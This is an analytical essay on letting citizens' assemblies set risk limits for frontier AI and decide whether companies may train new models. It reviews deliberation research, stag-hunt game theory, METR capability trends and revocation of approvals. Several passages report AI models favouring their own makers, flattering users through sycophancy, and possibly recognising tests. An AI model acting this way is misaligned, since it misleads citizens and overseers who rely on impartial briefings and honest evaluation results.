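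A limit is also useless if nobody can tell when a model exceeds it. American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, according to an OECD article, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Regulators can check that figure against tests in which engineers run parts until they break, and against the tens of millions of hours airlines fly each year. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models. The 166 experts surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that reliable methods of estimating the risks are lacking. A member of the public who replied to the accompanying consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

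An assembly could avoid part of this problem by setting a limit that experts then translate into tests. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template in which a model must not increase, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage. Citizens could choose both numbers, and experts could work out which hacking skills would push a model past the limit. The experts' translation would be uncertain, but everyone could tell it apart from the public's choice.

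It is still unclear whether ordinary people can choose such numbers. The panels in South Korea, South Australia and Cambridge approved or refused projects without naming a probability. Few people have a settled preference between one chance in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so organisers would have to ask the question in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

### Do citizens know enough?

Studies of deliberation give some reason to doubt the most common objection, that a random group of people cannot judge anything so technical. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews research in which participants learned facts about policy, changed their views in response to evidence and became more willing to accept outcomes they had not wanted. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make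 the decisions?* (2026) cites the record of Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body that runs public dialogues on science.

People who organise deliberations produce much of this evidence. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* says deliberation leaves people better informed, and it was written by someone who has run hundreds of deliberative polls. The Cambridge board, whose lay members seem to have judged the danger of gene splicing well, is a more independent example. Learning is also easier to measure where the facts are settled. Researchers can test whether participants know how much electricity comes from coal, but they have no settled figure for the probability of losing control of an AI system.

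The objection is strongest against asking citizens to estimate that probability and weakest against asking them to choose a limit. As Estlund argues, even perfect knowledge would not give experts the right to choose the limit.

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly opposed letting AI companies alone set the thresholds for advanced AI (−1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They most favored panels of stakeholders. When the survey listed six groups that might give input, the public received the least support, behind even the AI companies. Yet conflicts of interest worried the experts more than almost anything else they were asked about, and the public has fewer of those than the companies do.

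### Who writes the briefing?

The organisers of an assembly can steer it by choosing the question, as the sponsor of a poll can, and by choosing the witnesses. In a typical assembly, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), an advisory group prepares the material from which members learn the subject. This can go wrong, as it did at the British events of September 2007, where the ministry that wanted new reactors had the final say on the handouts. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx think highly of deliberative polls, but concede in *DeliberationBench* (2026) that the experts who choose the briefing material cannot do so from a "view from nowhere".

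In the example, whoever picks the ten experts largely determines the answer. Leaving out the most pessimistic expert might lower the top of the range from 5% to 0.8%. An assembly with a limit of 1% would then approve the model without any member changing their mind about acceptable risk.

A bland question can damage a public deliberation as much as a biased witness can. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, in the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, calls OpenAI's 2023 invitation to design democratic processes "too anodyne". OpenAI suggested topics such as how a chatbot should present disputed views. Participants in a well-run discussion of that topic would have had no reason to complain of bias, but they would not have discussed whether to build the next model.

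An assembly on a frontier model could give the company and its strongest critics equal space and time, as South Korea did with supporters and opponents in its reactor debate, and could let members call witnesses whom neither side had suggested. This addresses bias between two organised sides but does less for people whom neither side represents, such as those who would accept the model if another country shared control of it.

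### Secrets and dangerous details

Some of the evidence about a frontier model should not be shared with a panel of a hundred citizens. A test of whether the model can help make a pathogen may produce instructions for making one, and details of how a company protects its model weights would help people steal them.

Assembly members rarely need such details to choose or apply a limit. They need to know who ran the tests, how often the safeguards failed and how sure the testers are. A small panel with security clearance could read the full results and answer the assembly's questions in public. Critics of the company could nominate some of the panel's members.

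The assembly would still have to trust the panel about things it could not check. The earlier cases offer little guidance here, because most of the evidence about reactors and microbes was public. A company could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing results, so the panel, not the company, should decide what stays confidential.

### Who is missing from the room?

A random assembly of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Quotas help only with the characteristics that organisers think to include. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, ran experiments on what makes people feel that an assembly represents them. Age, sex and similar traits mattered, but political alignment and views on the subject, such as concern about climate change,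 mattered more. An assembly on AI that matched the census could therefore lack credibility if hardly any members were worried about AI, or hardly any were enthusiastic. Organisers would do better to balance it by attitudes to AI as well.

Voting rules also affect what an assembly can decide. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that assemblies often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support. This protects a large minority but can leave the assembly without a recommendation. If 60 of 100 members want a limit of 1% and the other 40 want 0.01%, neither limit passes.

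Minorities can also influence an assembly from outside it, as Aboriginal elders did in South Australia. An assembly needs to hear every important argument more than it needs a member from each group. Holding several assemblies at once on the same question would show how much a close vote depended on chance.

### Using AI to enlarge the discussion

Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that AI could let tens of thousands of people, instead of dozens, hold a structured discussion, but that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern such exercises. Landemore thinks that only a consultation held mainly online could keep up with AI.

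Enríquez and colleagues see three jobs for AI: prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and keeping the discussion civil. They want it to help people reason without reaching conclusions for them. In one experiment they cite, a chatbot that only asked users to explain their own reasons made their positions less extreme. In another, AI suggestions for rewording messages made political arguments more constructive without changing anyone's opinion of the policy. They acknowledge that these results come from carefully designed settings. They also warn that chatbots tend to agree with their users, known as sycophancy, which makes people's views more extreme. People notice bias in a chatbot that disagrees with them but not in one that flatters them.

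Summarising looks like the most useful of these jobs, but AI models tend to lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. In two further tests with 1,000 opinions each, the summaries captured less of the views of people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs but was only about 0.02 for how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups of a similar size showed almost no gap. The scores came from a model that was trained on human ratings but agreed only moderately with the human raters. Still, losing minority views is a problem for decisions about catastrophe, where one unusual objection may be the most important.

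Hewitt and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's minds in the way that a deliberative poll does. In the study, 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models for about ten minutes or chatted about travel. The proposals covered subjects such as tax, climate policy and chatbots. On average, the policy conversations moved opinions in much the same direction as earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, while the travel chats had no such effect. The six models' influence was very similar.

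Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Nobody could make the same comparison for a go/no-go decision on building a frontier model today, because there has not been a deliberative poll on that question. Even when a chat moves opinion in the same direction as a poll, it is not equivalent to deliberation, where people have to answer a neighbour who disagrees.

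### Sending a delegate

A more radical idea is to let AI agents deliberate while their users do other things. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that does this. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's opinions, and then joins discussions, writes statements and ranks other agents' statements. The user can correct anything the agent has written.

Most of the agents' opinions sounded alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". When agents interviewed users on the topic before writing, their opinions varied more, though there were only 33 of these to compare. Longer notes on a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The statements that agents most readily recognised as their own were also vague, scoring about 2 out of 5 for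 how easily a policymaker could act on them.

Only 8 of 91 users corrected an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Low and colleagues warn that such a system could distort a decision while appearing to have involved many people. In the example, a thousand delegates might endorse a limit of 1% because their underlying model tends to write that figure, and the result would look like a thousand votes.

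People who send an agent to deliberate for them also lose one of the main benefits of taking part, which is practice at deliberating. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) compares the ability to deliberate to a muscle that people maintain through practice.

### When the company's own model does the briefing

When citizens decide whether a company may build its next AI model, the chatbot that briefs them or summarises their views could come from that company or from a rival with a similar interest. On most other subjects, the company behind the chatbot has no stake in what the public decides.

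Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from four of the companies went easier on their own makers. On a scale from 0 (impartial) to 1 (total favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such bias. In one exchange, after reading a post about how it had consulted Elon Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, xAI's Grok told the user to change nothing and praised xAI's transparency.

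The bias in any one answer is too small to notice in conversation. But unlike a biased human facilitator, who affects one table, a biased model affects every table in the same way. Among the models that showed the bias, the newest showed it least, which could mean that companies are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

The bias can also affect forecasts. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher that the present kind of AI would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035 when the prompt named Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the prompt named Google. Neither forecast was about catastrophe, but citizens with a 1% limit would need the estimates in their briefing not to depend on whose model was being discussed.

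Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from several companies, or none, on political subjects. Using several should dilute each model's favouritism towards its own maker, but it would not remove a bias that all the models shared, such as a general optimism about AI. None of these experiments measured shared bias, but the six models in DeliberationBench had similar influence, which makes it worth checking. Hiding a model's identity from it might also reduce favouritism. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associated their own company and its chief executive with "good". When researchers gave the models a false identity, the preference moved to the new company, even a fictitious one.

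It is safer to have people write the briefing, have both camps check it, and use AI only for clerical work such as sorting replies. That work does not need a frontier model. In the comparison of 18 summarisers, the best scored 0.62 out of 1 and the smallest, which could run on a laptop, scored 0.55. An assembly could use a publicly funded model such as Switzerland's Apertus with little loss of quality.

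Organisers would still have to check the summary. The delegates' owners mostly did not correct their own agents, so it would be unwise to rely on participants to spot errors. Paid readers could compare a random sample of the original replies with the summary, starting with the least popular opinions.

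## How could a citizens' assembly enter a decision to build?

Even a well-briefed assembly can affect a decision to build only if the people who can start or stop a training run have a reason to listen to it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that companies and governments have such a reason. Each would gain from a slower race but cannot trust the others to slow down, and an assembly they all trusted could provide the trust they lack in each other. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs and is now its cyber ambassador.

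The essay appeared on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace. Altman had agreed within hours and matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Musk had replied "Dario is right," but the race continued. Landemore and Tang see two nested races, with American companies competing against each other while the United States competes with China. The main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules at home is the fear that China will win. An international slowdown would remove that argument.

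### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare both races to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter also sees a hare, a small but certain meal, and if one of them chases it, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can take by racing on alone.

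Some invented numbers show how much trust this takes. Say a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits while someone else chases a hare gets nothing. With one partner, waiting pays only if the partner is more than 75% likely to wait too, because 4 × 0.75 = 3. Each of the five main American developers has four rivals. If each rival independently keeps its word with probability *q*, waiting pays only when

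4 × *q*⁴ > 3

so *q* must be above about 93%. Companies that would all prefer a slower race can therefore keep racing, and every new competitor raises the level of trust they need.

Game theorists distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the others are holding back is enough to keep everyone cooperating, without a world government to force them. The same evidence makes defecting more tempting in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival known to have paused is easy to overtake.

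Which game the companies and countries are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 5 to a country, a shared slowdown is worth 4, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If racing alone has a probability *c* of ending in catastrophe, it is worth 5 × (1 − *c*), which is less than 4 only when *c* is above 20%. That threshold is lower for a government that scores a catastrophe below 0 (5% if the score is −15). A government that thinks the danger is tiny would rather win the race alone than join a shared slowdown, so it is not in a stag hunt. President Trump seems to hold that view. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his answer to the calls for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI, wins".

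### What company evaluators cannot do

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance needs someone to verify what each player is doing and a witness whom all the players believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could do the verifying. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the thresholds they use to judge a model, so a rival company has little reason to rely on the result, and a rival government has less. The essay proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier developers and national governments.

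The assembly's most useful contribution would be to choose the limit that evaluators test models against, since a company that sets its own limit can also change it. The assembly could also hear the evaluators' findings and declare in public whether a company had kept to the limit, and its members would have no shares or contracts that depended on the answer.

Independence from governments would be harder to achieve than independence from companies. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. The Chinese members would return to a government that could punish them for their votes, though a secret ballot would help. American politicians could easily dismiss a body with four Americans in it, even though that number is fair to the people at risk. The assembly would also depend on evaluators having access everywhere, but the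 pledges that Landemore and Tang describe come from two American companies.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore had published a broader plan in August. Given a few years, she would hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be that much time, she proposes three tiers, starting with the fastest.

The first tier, a consultation through the companies' chatbots, would produce an interim draft within months. The draft would describe what a large share of humanity wants AI to do and what it must never do. Reporting results by region could keep a Western emphasis on individual privacy, for example, from hiding an emphasis on development and control of national data that is more common in Africa and India.

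In the second tier, participants would talk to each other online in real time, with AI facilitators, to test the first draft and replace parts of it. In the third tier, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace everything before it. If AI advances as fast as some people fear, the world would at least have the early drafts.

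Landemore supports her warning about the chatbots' biases by citing an investigation by *The Economist*. It compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. If several models debated the draft, there would be a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

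She answers the charge that chatbot users don't represent humanity by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. That is a fair reply for a document about what AI is for, which people can amend, but a poor one for approving a model that might cause a catastrophe, because people might never get the chance to correct the mistake. Her suggested questions also suit such a document better than an approval decision. They cover what people want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it, but not whether a company may build the next model.

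### Other models for a global assembly

Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, compared the possible formats in a 2024 paper, *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*. It set out five templates. The last column of the table considers how each would suit a decision to build:

| Template | How it works | For a decision to build |
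|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and reports | Citizens examine what governments and scientists have produced | Reaches officials at the right moment, but they have already chosen the subject |
| Independent global assembly | One group, chosen by lot, represents the world | Can give a clear answer, but is slow and has no government behind it |
| Distributed dialogues | Local groups around the world discuss shared material | Reaches many people, but organisers cannot simply add up the results into a yes or no |
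| Online collective intelligence | Large numbers take part through software | Fast, but with little time for evidence, and it misses people without internet access |
| AI added to other deliberations | Assemblies on other subjects also discuss AI | Cheap, but AI gets a small share of the time |

Landemore's tiers combine three of these templates, starting with online collective intelligence, because none of them is both quick and thorough.

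People have already tried an independent global assembly. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on the climate crisis picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local organisations near each place recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose one from each group. The 100 members deliberated online for 68 hours over about eleven weeks, with interpreters, and presented a first version of their declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. This showed that a group chosen by lot from the whole world can deliberate and agree on a text. But no government had promised to respond, and the negotiators in Glasgow had no duty to consider the declaration.

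The project continues as the Global Citizens' Assembly and supports a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI. Connected by Data runs the campaign's secretariat for now. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports that more than 50 people attended the first meeting in March 2026 and aimed to have a presence in Geneva by July, when the United Nations would hold its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

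According to MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis, researchers say* (2026), the group launched its white paper on the sidelines of the Dialogue on 7 July. The paper asks for the infrastructure to link local assemblies with international decisions. A session followed on 8 July, after the official Dialogue had ended, at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. Its co-organisers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Geneva Graduate Institute (full list in Connected by Data's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (2026)).

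The Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The main themes CADE picks out from the summary include closing the gaps in AI between rich and poor countries, protecting children, and "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means meetings with organisations. They do not include citizens' assemblies.

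The campaign has since held workshops on a toolkit for community assemblies. It hopes that hundreds of these assemblies will feed into the next Dialogue, but at the end of July it had no dedicated budget for its next steps (Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026)). New co-chairs were planning the second Dialogue in November, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). So far, the Citizens' Track has won attention and allies but no formal place in the proceedings. A formal place would not by itself give the track a say in a decision to build, because the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not license models.

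### How far AI advances while an assembly sits

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

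France's Citizens' Convention on Climate sat from October 2019 to June 2020, about nine months. An assembly on frontier AI that took as long would span

9 ÷ 3.6 = 2.5 doublings

and 2^2.5 is about 5.7, so the tasks that models can complete would become nearly six times as long while the members deliberated. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, models would be completing tasks of about 153 hours, almost four working weeks, by the time the members voted.

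| Process | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's reactor panel, study period only | 33 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| The same panel, from announcement to verdict | 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| France's climate convention | 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Ireland, from the assembly's first working weekend to the abortion referendum | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |

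The trend may not continue, and a model that can do tasks six times as long is not six times as dangerous. But the evidence that experts gave in the first month would describe models two or three generations old by the last month. The 40 members of the Swiss assembly on AI wrote in their report, published by EPFL (2025), that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

Deliberation takes up little of this time. The 40 members of the Snohomish County assembly worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, which would fit into one week. Recruitment, the gaps between weekend sessions and the politicians' response take much longer. Choosing people by lot also saves time because, as Tang told Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, 1,000 randomly chosen people tend to agree on the same thing as 100,000 would.

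### One verdict, advance rules or a standing assembly

The simplest arrangement is for the assembly to give one verdict per model. Members have a definite thing to judge, and their verdict stays accurate as long as the company does not change the model. But after a nine-month wait, the company's model would be far behind those of rivals that had not waited. A company that completes a new model every three months would have three waiting at any time.

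Rules set in advance avoid the queue, but an assembly has to set limits well above what current models can do. Suppose members decide that no company may train a model with a time horizon above 100 hours until certain safeguards are ready. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach 100 in about 6.8 months, before a nine-month assembly had reported. A limit of 300 hours would leave about three and a half months after the report to pass the rule into law. Time horizon is also a crude measure of danger. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would not go out of date in this way, but experts cannot yet measure that probability reliably.

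A standing assembly would already have its members, staff and briefing in place when a question arose, so it could answer in weeks. Paris has had one since 2021, with 100 residents chosen by lot for about a year at a time. Claudia Chwalisz's essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* examines how its members draft measures with the city's legislators. In 2024 the city council adopted the assembly's bill on homelessness.

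Permanent members would be easier to influence, though, because lobbyists would know who they were and the members would come to depend on the same officials and experts. Replacing a quarter of them every three months would limit this. Members would also need fresh briefings throughout, because on the present trend AI time horizons would grow about tenfold over a full year of service.

The two approaches work best together. A large assembly could take several months to set the limits. A standing panel could then rule quickly on whether a particular model fell within them and tell the assembly when a limit was out of date.

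### Who convenes it, and what it asks

Landemore would let companies start the process and have the UN convene the final assembly, so that the companies do not own it. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had earlier proposed keeping the roles further apart in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. The UN would commission the assembly, and separate groups would design it. That separation is valuable whoever the sponsor is. South Korea used a similar separation when a committee ran the president's reactor poll.

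A UN assembly would represent everyone at risk but could not order a company to do anything. An assembly convened by the American government would leave out most of the people at risk, but Congress could write the assembly's limit into a licensing law.

The question also has to allow for what rivals do, because in a stag hunt each player's best choice depends on the others' choices. A member might reasonably want her country to stop if other countries stop and to carry on with strict safeguards if they do not. If she is asked only whether to proceed, she has to guess what they will do. A better question would be something like: "Under what conditions, if any, may a company train a model that passes this threshold, (a) if the other leading developers accept the same conditions and (b) if they do not?" The words "if any", borrowed from South Australia's question, would let members refuse altogether.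 If the members gave a strict answer to (a) and a looser one to (b), governments could offer to follow the strict answer if China did the same and the looser one if it did not.

### How many votes

The voting threshold determines which side prevails when an assembly is divided. In South Korea, 59.5% of the panel voted to finish the reactors. A rule requiring two thirds in favour of building would have left them unfinished, while one requiring two thirds in favour of stopping would have let construction resume even if a smaller majority had opposed it. The organisers of an assembly on frontier AI should therefore announce before the vote what happens if neither side reaches the threshold. The rules should make building the harder option, because a later assembly could reverse a refusal but not a decision to build.

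Chance also affects close votes. Suppose 55% of the public would approve a model once informed. A random panel of 100 would still fail to produce a majority for it about 18% of the time. Three such panels, with their votes counted together, would fail about 5% of the time.

### What France and Ireland did with the results

President Macron promised in 2019 that the proposals of France's climate convention would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. The 150 members produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions. Macron rejected three of them within days, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. Ministers and parliament weakened others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half. They also wanted a tax on cars heavier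 than 1,400 kilograms, but the government set the threshold at 1,800. Macron also promised a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, and the referendum never took place.

Early in 2021 the members graded the government's response at 3.3 out of 10. They had some reason to be angry, although the convention did lead to laws that ministers would probably not have proposed themselves. Macron's promise was too vague to hold him to. It covered 149 measures, set no conditions for rejecting one and left the president to judge whether he had kept it. An assembly's answer to one question about a model would be harder to weaken.

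Ireland links assemblies to votes more firmly, mainly because only a referendum can change its constitution. The government promised to answer each report from the 2012–14 Convention on the Constitution, made up of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, in parliament within four months. In May 2015 the government put two of the proposals to voters, who approved same-sex marriage by 62% and rejected a lower minimum age for presidents by 73%. The assembly on abortion led to another referendum in 2018.

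Voters can also reject a government's changes to an assembly's recommendation. An Irish assembly on gender equality wanted the constitution to oblige the state to support care. The government offered voters weaker wording, under which the state would "strive" to support it, and in March 2024 about 74% voted no. Some opponents thought the text too weak and others disliked the whole idea, so not everyone who voted no was defending the assembly's proposal. Even in Ireland, ministers decide whether to hold a referendum and how to word it, and they have not acted on many other assembly recommendations.

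Taiwan provides a faster example. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to impersonate famous people. It then chose 447 people to deliberate in groups of about ten, and Tang recalls that a participant had to persuade the rest of the table before an idea could go forward. The final package of proposals won the agreement of 85% of participants, and the others said they could live with it. Parties across the legislature backed the package, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Tang was the minister responsible, so this account is not neutral, and other measures may have contributed to the fall. The government also had power over every platform that wanted to do business in Taiwan, while no one has such power over every frontier developer.

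The UN's forums on AI are weaker than any of these on the duty to respond. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, reports that participants at a July event in Geneva agreed that such forums let people exchange views but do not show how their contributions shape the outcome. For a frontier model, the assembly's verdict should take effect unless the licensing agency gives written reasons within, say, 30 days for departing from it.

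### Taking an approval back

An assembly that approves a model on today's evidence needs a way to reverse its decision, as British ministers have with reactor designs. A company can switch off a model within hours if it runs only on computers the company controls, but nobody can recall a model whose weights have been published, because anyone may have a copy. An assembly should therefore decide separately whether to allow a company to publish the weights, and apply a much stricter standard.

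In an emergency, officials would have to suspend a model first, and the assembly could then confirm or lift the suspension. Slow-moving problems are harder because hospitals and businesses may rely on a model after a year, and the pressure to leave it running grows as withdrawing it becomes more damaging. Approvals could lapse after a fixed period unless the assembly renews them, so a company would have to make its case again with evidence from actual use. Revoking approval would not help after a lasting loss of human control, so the power to revoke cannot justify approving a model that carries a serious risk of one.

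### The objections

Landemore accepts the most obvious objection, that nobody would have to obey a global assembly. She compares the text it would produce to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which no court can enforce but which governments invoke and campaigners cite. She also expects that those who refuse to comply would be excluded from joint safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing power, and would lose diplomatic credibility. She does not claim that this guarantees compliance, and notes that signatories violate the Declaration every day.

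The comparison is not very reassuring, because the treaties that gave the Declaration's rights legal force took effect in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration. That is far too slow for frontier AI. Exclusion from chip deals would also put little pressure on the two main competitors, since American companies design most of the advanced chips and the United States already restricts China's access to them. It could have more influence on other countries whose cooperation both want.

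An assembly can have power over companies only if a government gives it that power. The United States could do this for its own developers without waiting for other countries, by making an assembly's limit a condition of a licence, but the limit would not bind China. Landemore and Tang reply that China, too, would do better from a shared slowdown than from a race that might ruin everyone, and needs only assurance that others will slow down as well. It is unclear whether China's leaders agree, and the diplomacy is not encouraging. The summits of summer 2026, including the UN's Dialogue, exposed a growing split between the two countries, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates.

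A second worry is that whoever pays for the assembly will shape it. The sum needed is modest, since France's convention cost a little over €5 million, but the organisations most likely to offer it are AI companies, governments and foundations with strong views on AI. Landemore relies on the UN to stop companies from taking control of a process they started. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would protect the assembly better than sponsors' goodwill and also solve the campaigners' budget problem.

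The last objection is that delay favours rivals. Landemore's answer is the quick first tier, which would produce a draft within months. But the assembly, which has experts and evidence and could best judge a model, would still come last. A better answer is to set the limits before any company has a model waiting, so that members can deliberate while companies continue development below the limits. Delay would then begin only when a company reached a limit, and under a common rule every other company that reached it would have to stop too. A country that adopted the rule alone would still fall behind the others, by about one doubling for every 3.6 months that its companies waited.
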